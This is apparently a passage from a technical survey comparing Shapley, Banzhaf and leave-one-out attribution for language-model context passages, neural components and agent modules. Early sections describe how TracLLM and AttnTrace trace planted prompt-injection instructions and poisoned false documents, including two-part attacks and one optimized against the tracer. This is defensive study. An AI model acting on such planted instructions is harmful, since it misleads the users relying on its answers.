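Suppose the prompt contains just one copy of each height passage, A and C. Neither produces the answer "Alice" without the other, so the single-passage score gives both zero. Wang and colleagues built attacks of this kind against GPT-4o-mini. In one, the first passage stated someone's favorite phrase and the second told the model to answer with that phrase. The single-passage score found 14 percent of the planted passages, and TracLLM found 95 percent. In a similar test with pairs of false documents, the figures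 were 36 and 91 percent.

The Shapley value gives A and C 1/2 each, because each makes a difference only when it arrives second. Wang and colleagues regard the orders in which a passage arrives too early as noise that dilutes its score, so they average only the largest fifth of each passage's marginal contributions (four, with 20 arrival orders).

This trimmed average gives A and C a score of 1 each. It also reduces the dilution that copies cause. When any one of five copies is enough, each copy makes a difference in a fifth of the orders, so its trimmed score is 1, while its Shapley value is 0.2. With ten copies, the trimmed score is 0.5 and the Shapley value is 0.1. In the original height example, with both A and B present, A and B each get a trimmed score of 5/6 and C gets 1.

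Trimmed scores violate two of Shapley's axioms. Efficiency fails because the scores of A and C sum to 2 when the total is 1. Linearity fails because the best orders for one value function may not be the best for another. Let v be 1 when both A and C are present, and let w be 1 when at least one of them is. Each passage has a trimmed score of 1 in both v and w. In the combined game v + w, each passage adds 1 in every order, so its trimmed score is 1, whereas linearity requires 2.

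The trimmed average still satisfies symmetry and the null-player axiom if the analyst measures v exactly and uses every order. With noisy measurements, some of the largest fifth of marginal contributions are large only because of measurement error. If the errors in the marginal contributions are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a passage with no effect scores about 1.4σ. A passage that usually makes the output less likely can also score high, because the trimmed average discards most of the decreases. These defects matter less for listing suspect passages than for dividing blame or money.

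The evidence that trimming helps is mixed. Trimming improved accuracy only slightly on MuSiQue, but it raised the share of correct picks from 0.78 to 0.90 on NQ with five false documents.

The TracLLM results in the table also don't come from Shapley scores alone. The method runs its search with single-passage, leave-one-out and trimmed Shapley scores, doubles the leave-one-out scores, and gives each passage the highest of the three. This covers the two simple cases well, since the single-passage score detects copies and leave-one-out detects passages that all have to be present. In the mixed height example, both of these scores are zero for A and B, and only Shapley's averaging over orders detects them. Wang and colleagues found that no single method was consistently best, and that the combination matched or beat the best one in most settings.

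### Reading attention weights

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later and faster method from the same research group, computes no marginal contributions. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each output token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) draws on each earlier token. Averaging these weights over a whole passage works only moderately well, because a few tokens, often punctuation marks, receive most of the attention. AttnTrace therefore averages the weights of only the five most attended tokens in each passage.

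Copies also dilute attention, because an attention head's weights add up to one and similar passages share them. AttnTrace reduces this effect by drawing 30 random subsets that each contain 40 percent of the passages, and averaging a passage's scores over them. It never compares the output's probability with and without a passage, so it doesn't calculate a semivalue, although the procedure looks similar.

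On the false documents, 89 to 96 percent of AttnTrace's picks were correct, compared with 78 to 89 percent for TracLLM. On the injected instructions, AttnTrace was equally accurate or slightly better. It was 15 to 19 times as fast, taking 6 to 44 seconds per output. In the two-part attacks, it found 98 percent of the planted passages in the injection test and 99 percent in the false-document test.

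Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals, but another model's weights can work as a substitute. When Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs of GPT-5, they found 92 percent of the planted instructions on MuSiQue. Deleting the passages they identified reduced the attack's success rate from 60 percent to zero. They also report that AttnTrace withstood an attack optimized against it.

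However, an attention score doesn't predict the effect of deleting a passage, so it is weak evidence in a dispute about causes. An investigator could use AttnTrace to find five suspect passages, then measure v for all 32 combinations of them while leaving the other passages in place. These 32 values are enough to calculate exact scores under every concept for that five-player game.

### Passages that a model cites but does not use

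Planted falsehoods are relatively easy to trace because the model would rarely produce them otherwise. In the three injection datasets, the wrong answers never appeared without the attack. True statements are harder to trace because the model may have learned the fact in training and cite a passage that merely agrees with it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered from retrieved passages or from memory. When a value, such as a year, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it in the passages with a false value and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. Depending on the model, this happened for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims. In the four largest models, at least 89 percent of these claims still carried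 a citation.

The percentages depend on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6 percent when the value was changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent when it was changed by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects a doubtful source.

Abbas and colleagues then checked whether attribution methods could tell, without editing the passages, which claims came from the model's memory. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the average over the six models.

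| What the method compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The sentence's probability with and without particular passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| The sentence's probability with and without all the passages | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The model's predictions for the disputed value alone, with and without all the passages | 0.79 |

How much of the answer was measured mattered more than which method was used. A sentence contains about a dozen tokens, and only one or a few carry the disputed value, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the relevant change. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507, about the same as guessing and slightly below leave-one-out at 0.541. Measuring only the disputed value scored 0.779. Because the disputed value is part of the answer, this choice changes the value function v but not the players. An auditor can make the same change before computing any semivalue.

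The best method can't tell which passage was responsible, because it compares the full set of passages with none at all. That difference is the total that an efficient rule would divide among the passages. The method also requires knowing where the disputed value is. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer instead, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

A deeper problem is that when a model has memorized a fact, removing the passage that states it changes little, whether or not the model used the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but its answer followed the edited passage for 191 of these. Among the claims that the model could already produce from memory, even the token-level comparison had an AUROC of only 0.651.

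### Paying the sources of an answer

Search tools that answer questions directly send fewer readers to publishers, so several researchers have proposed paying the sources behind each answer. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, avoid the question of what the model used by defining v through support. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value for one point is the rating of its best source, and v is a weighted sum over the points:

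v(S) = Σ_j w_j × max_{i in S} r_ij

Here r_ij is the rating of source i on point j, and w_j is the weight of point j. Shapley values are linear and v is a sum over points, so the analyst can calculate exact values for each point separately and add them. Suppose an answer has one key point, which sources X and Y support with ratings of 0.9 and 0.6. Both cover the first 0.6, so they share it equally, and X alone gets the remaining 0.3. X therefore scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.3, so X would receive $40 of a $60 payment and Y would receive $20.

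Once the ratings exist, MaxShapley needs no further runs of the model. In tests with six candidate sources per question, Patel and colleagues compared the highest-scoring sources with those that human annotators considered relevant. On the MuSiQue questions, the overlap was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, and MaxShapley used 5.4 percent of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed. KernelSHAP used about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

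On two of the three datasets, MaxShapley matched the annotators' judgments more closely than the full Shapley calculation. The full calculation generates a new answer for every coalition and uses a language model to grade it, and these grades can be inconsistent. Two answers with the same meaning averaged 0.3 and 1.0. Repeating the grading would not remove this error, because each answer got nearly the same grade every time.

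MaxShapley credits a passage for supporting the answer, whether or not the passage caused it. A publisher gets credit for a relevant article even if the model could have stated the fact without it, which removes the objection that publishers might raise against a causal score. But the method would also credit a passage that the model never used.

Patel and colleagues say that counting only the best source for each point avoids overpaying near-duplicates, but copying is still profitable because this v is submodular. If X submits its article twice, three players share the first 0.6 and two share the next 0.3, so X's total rises from $40 to $46.67 and Y's payment falls from $20 to $13.33. Patel and colleagues also describe a version that gives extra credit when several sources agree, and warn that this version may require removing or grouping copies first.

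Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, take the opposite approach and keep v as the measured quality of a generated summary. They used Amazon reviews of 24 products, retrieved eight reviews for each query, and compared simple payment rules with Shapley values. Equal payments differed from the Shapley values by more than 150 percent on average. Payments proportional to each review's relevance to the query differed by more than 30 percent.

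The comparison defines fairness as the Shapley value, so these errors show how far the rules are from Shapley but can't show that the rules are unfair. Percentage errors also exaggerate differences for reviews that contribute almost nothing. If a review's Shapley share is 2 percent of the payment, an equal split among eight reviews gives it 12.5 percent, an error of 525 percent. Relevance payments are still clearly vulnerable to manipulation, because a copy of a review is as relevant as the original and earns as much.

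To reduce computation, Ye and Yoganarasimhan group similar reviews, calculate Shapley values for the groups, and divide each group's value equally among its reviews. Grouping prevents copies from gaining credit as separate players, but equal division still rewards whoever submits more copies, as Burnat and Davidson found with accounts.

### Comparing Shapley and Banzhaf on the same prompts

None of these experiments ranks the same passages by both exact Shapley and exact Banzhaf values. The closest is Wang and colleagues' comparison of Shapley sampling with ContextCite. At similar running times, ContextCite was more accurate on all three injection datasets, with 72 to 90 percent of its picks correct against 68 to 79 percent for Shapley. In a smaller test on ten documents with more computation, Shapley matched TracLLM while ContextCite remained less accurate. The smaller test's result fits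 the theory, because redundant copies lose credit faster under Banzhaf than under Shapley, but ContextCite's penalty on small scores may also have contributed.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, calculated exact Banzhaf values for four-part prompts to test whether one part, an arbitrary number, would pull six small models' estimates toward it, as it does with people. Higher numbers usually raised the estimates, but in GPT-Neo-125M they often lowered the number's Banzhaf score. The definition of v can explain this, because the score averages the effect on the log-probabilities of all 101 possible answers, from 0 to 100 percent. A shift from low answers to high ones can therefore largely cancel out. A Shapley value computed from the same v would have the same problem.

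*Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (Katar, 2026) offers indirect evidence on how far the two concepts can differ. The players were the words of 24 twelve-word sentences, and v measured how strongly a model judged the sentence to be positive. Katar measured v for all 4,096 coalitions of each sentence in six models. Interactions among three or more words accounted for 14 to 27 percent of the variation in v, and the rest came from single words and pairs.

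Shapley and Banzhaf give equal scores in unanimity games with one or two members, so their scores can differ only because of those larger interactions. For these short sentences, the two concepts agree on most of what determines v, although the remainder could change the order of words with similar scores. Longer prompts with several copies of a passage can have much stronger large interactions. Valencia-Clavijo and Katar both measured every coalition, so their data would be enough to compare the two rankings without running a model again.

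## Experiments on neural components and agent parts

When an experimenter switches off a neuron or an attention head, the later layers still need a numerical input in place of its output, and the choice of that input becomes part of the value function v. The remaining components may compensate for the loss, and a network missing many components may stop working altogether.

### What replaces a missing component

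Researchers usually replace a component's output with zero (zero ablation), its average over many prompts (mean ablation) or its output on a different prompt (resample ablation). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They studied how four small language models judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. If a neuron outputs a on a statement and a′ on its partner, replacing the output with r gives a dose of:

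λ = (2r − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the output for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Replacing either output with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0. Replacing the output with zero gives a dose of −4 for the true statement, so the later layers receive a much stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement itself would produce. For the false statement the dose is +4, which strengthens the correct signal. Zero ablation therefore doesn't measure the effect of losing the neuron's information, and neither does any semivalue computed from these measurements.

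The same choice arises for whole modules of an agent, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats planning, reasoning, action and reflection as four players. An absent module still runs, but on a weaker default model, Llama-3-8B. The Shapley values divide the improvement over the default among the four modules. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four, success on math problems rises from 18.0 to 83.4 percent, and the action module gets 44 of the 65 percentage points gained.

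Yang and colleagues repeated a test on robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default and checked, for each module, whether pairs of tested models kept the same order. The order held for 92 percent of pairs for reasoning but only 58 percent for reflection, where unrelated rankings would agree on about half. An auditor who reports such scores should therefore name the default and try at least one other.

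### Compensation between components

Much of the evidence on compensation comes from GPT-2 small and one simple task. A prompt mentions Mary and Bob, then states that Bob gave something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. If researchers switch these off, other heads, called backup name movers, do some of the copying.

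*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two standard tests of a component. Noising inserts the component's output from an altered prompt into an otherwise normal run. Denoising inserts the component's normal output into a run on the altered prompt. If a component counts as absent when it runs on the altered prompt, noising gives the leave-one-out score and denoising gives the weighted Banzhaf value for p = 0.

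The two tests can rank the same heads differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their effect in each setting. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th when the rest of the model ran on the altered prompt, but between 15th and 128th when it ran normally. Nine other heads, which act almost entirely through interactions with the rest of the model, all ranked in the top 26 when it ran normally, but between 19th and 139th when it ran on the altered prompt. Leave-one-out misses the backup heads for the same reason it misses duplicate passages. Shapley and Banzhaf average over mixed settings, so they can give credit to both kinds of head.

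Compensation need not mean that a spare part switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that already push against the model's verdict during normal operation. As they weakened the main signal, this opposition weakened too. Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution of such a component follows a straight line:

contribution = own effect + γ × λ

A negative γ means that the component counteracts the main signal. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers reversed the signal more strongly. Leave-one-out would score this neuron as harmful, while a concept that gives weight to coalitions without the main signal could score it as helpful. The evidence comes from one task and was measured at a single word of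 the answer.

An investigator who suspects a backup can remove the main components first and then score the rest, which measures their marginal contributions to smaller coalitions. This only works if the investigator removes the right components. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the probability that a known backup head ranked above another head was 0.92 when the removed set also included one unrelated head, and 0.74 when it included four. Some models may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found no compact backup after removing the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from nonliving things, though the search could have missed one spread over many components.

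### Networks with too few components left

Suppose a network has 100 equally important components and works only if at least 90 of them are present. Let v be 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. A component makes a difference only when exactly 89 of the other 99 are present.

| | Score of each component |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, p = 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Shapley value | 0.01 |
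| Raw Banzhaf value | about 2 × 10^−17 |

Leave-one-out gives zero because the network still works without any one component. The raw Banzhaf value is almost zero because nearly all its weight falls on networks with about half their components, which don't work. Shapley gives every coalition size equal weight, so it always includes the critical size, but 89 percent of its weight falls on coalitions too small for one more component to make a difference. A high p concentrates the measurements where the network is close to failing. This is a good reason for COAR, the 2024 method of Shah and colleagues, to leave 90 to 95 percent of the components running.

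Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley (2020) was the first well-known application of these concepts to components. According to Zhang and colleagues, it reduces computation by sampling and by using a bandit algorithm to find the neurons with large scores. Dixit and colleagues later applied Shapley values to larger and more varied networks. They set the outputs of neurons and image filters to zero, and left the chosen experts out of Mixtral's calculation.

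Estimating the experts' scores from 1,000 random arrival orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor. One expert near the start of the network was important for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 points from 87.8 percent, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. On a separate set of school math problems, where the full model scored about 65 percent, removing the 70 experts with the lowest arithmetic scores lowered accuracy by 14 points. Removing the 40 with the highest scores reduced it to zero. A random half of the experts would lack about 20 of those 40 and more than 100 others, so many of the coalitions used to compute a raw Banzhaf value would probably fail completely.

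Training also affects how widely a network distributes its computation across neurons. Dixit and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, some with a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. The network trained without the penalty still classified half the digits correctly after losing its top 40.

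Their experiment on an image generator shows why a component's score can be hard to interpret. Because the Shapley value is linear, they could compute a separate score for every pixel and identify the filters that draw teeth. With those filters removed, the generator still produced realistic faces, but with closed-lip smiles. A score based on how realistic the faces look would therefore suggest that the filters hardly matter, even though the pixel scores show that they draw teeth.

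In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions between attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They set random groups of heads to zero, measured accuracy on history questions, and fitted decision trees to the results. Deleting heads based on this fit left a more accurate model than deleting them based on a linear fit with one score per head. Interactions were stronger in deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

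Their method breaks v down into one coefficient F(S) for each group of heads S, and both concepts follow from these coefficients:

- Banzhaf(i) = −2 × F({i})
- Shapley(i) = −2 × Σ_S F(S) / |S|, over groups S that contain i and have an odd number of members

Anyone with the fitted coefficients could therefore compare the two rankings.

### Three channels of one attention head

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) uses a game small enough to solve exactly. The players are the three channels of an attention head, its queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V). The head compares a query with keys to decide which earlier words to draw on, then copies information from those words through its values. Channels in the coalition use their activations from the original prompt, and the others use their activations from an altered prompt. The value of a coalition is how far the head's output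 points toward the right answer.

Saurez and colleagues calculate the channels' Shapley values from all eight coalitions. On the task with Mary and Bob, the query channel dominates in the name movers, and the key channel in heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

Choosing Banzhaf instead of Shapley could not change the order of the channels. With three players, the Shapley value minus the raw Banzhaf value is d_T/12 for every player, where d_T is the interaction among all three. In the height example, A, B and C each score 1/12 lower under Shapley. The channels' shares of the total can still differ between the two concepts, and leave-one-out can order the channels differently.

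### Five parts of an agent

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) measured every coalition of five components that developers commonly add to an agent's prompt: tool use, structured reasoning, reflection on each step, memory for facts found so far, and planning. The main test used 100 questions that require facts from several articles, and v is the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Liu published all 32 values for both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the table below gives exact scores for those measurements.

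| | Shapley, 8B | Banzhaf, 8B | Leave-one-out, 8B | Shapley, 70B | Banzhaf, 70B | Leave-one-out, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.302 | 0.316 | 0.276 |
| Reasoning | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.003 | 0.007 | −0.011 |
| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.017 | −0.057 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.019 | −0.044 | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.062 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.033 | −0.003 | −0.023 | −0.019 | −0.033 |

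Tool use ranks first everywhere, but the tool instructions also include the command for submitting an answer. An agent without them lacks both the search tool and the normal way to finish, so its low score is weak evidence of how much searching alone contributes.

For the 8B model, Shapley and Banzhaf rank the components identically, with planning last, while leave-one-out puts memory last. For the 70B model, all three rankings differ. Reflection moves the most, from second under Banzhaf to third under Shapley and fourth under leave-one-out. It lowers the score by 0.022 when added to the bare model and by 0.057 when added to the other four components, but raises it by 0.02 to 0.03 on average when one to three other components are present. Banzhaf puts seven eighths of its weight on those cases with one to three other components, and Shapley puts three fifths.

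Random variation could explain most of the disagreement. When Liu repeated some of the 8B tests with ten random seeds, the standard deviation for a single configuration was typically about 0.04. If these errors are independent, the noise is about 0.06 in a leave-one-out score, 0.02 in a Shapley value and 0.01 in a raw Banzhaf value. Averaging over the ten seeds changes memory's leave-one-out score from −0.044 to +0.007, so memory probably ranked last because of chance variation in one run.

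Liu also fitted a constant plus one number per component to the 32 values for the 8B model. When all 32 values are weighted equally, the fitted component numbers are the raw Banzhaf values. The fit explains 92 percent of the variance, which Liu takes as evidence that the components' effects are mostly additive. But tool use alone accounts for 86 percent, so the 92 percent figure is little evidence about the other four components, which explain only about two fifths of the remaining variance.

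Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. The 8B effect persisted over ten seeds, at −0.040, but the 70B result comes from a single run of a compressed model. On the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and the full agent 0.398. An auditor should therefore not apply a component's score from one model or task to another.

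Very little evidence compares the concepts on components. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 overview of attribution methods lists Shapley as the only game-theoretic concept applied to components, although linear fits such as COAR amount to Banzhaf values. Liu's data allow an exact comparison, but they cover only five players and are too noisy to determine the order of four of them.

### When parts help only in combination

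In a submodular game, a component never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Five components allow 325 such comparisons, and Liu found violations in 183 of them, or 56 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 43 to 66 percent). This is weak evidence against submodularity, because pure noise would produce violations in about half of the comparisons, a rate within that interval.

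Liu relies more on the ratio between a component's gain in the smaller coalition and its gain in the larger one. The median ratio is 0.52, and Liu treats any ratio below 1 as a departure from submodularity. This is correct when gains are positive, but many gains here are negative. A component that lowers the score by 0.01 in a small coalition and by 0.02 in a larger one has a ratio of 0.5 but still satisfies submodularity.

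The most convincing violations are cases where a component changes from harmful to helpful. In the single run, structured reasoning lowered the 8B model's score by 0.067 when added to tool use, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. No single violation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ten-seed averages showed a similar but smaller reversal, with reasoning lowering the score by 0.018 when added to tool use alone and raising it by 0.027 when reflection was also present.

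Guarantees proved for submodular games do not carry over to such a system, including Han and colleagues' theorem that copying never lowers a player's total Shapley value. Suppose the 8B game includes the reasoning component twice, and the second copy has no effect when the first is present. The component's total Shapley value then falls from 0.027 to 0.022, as with the copied passage in the height example, while its total raw Banzhaf value stays at 0.012.

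Greedy selection, which builds an agent by adding whichever component helps most at each step, also loses its usual guarantee of coming close to the best combination. Liu reports that it fails on a set of math problems, stopping at tool use alone with 22 percent accuracy. But in the published figures, adding reflection raises accuracy to 33 percent, and then adding reasoning raises it to 43 percent, the highest of any combination. Starting from tool use, greedy selection also finds the best score on the article questions for both Llama models. The method can still work without the guarantee, but a developer has to check the result against other combinations.
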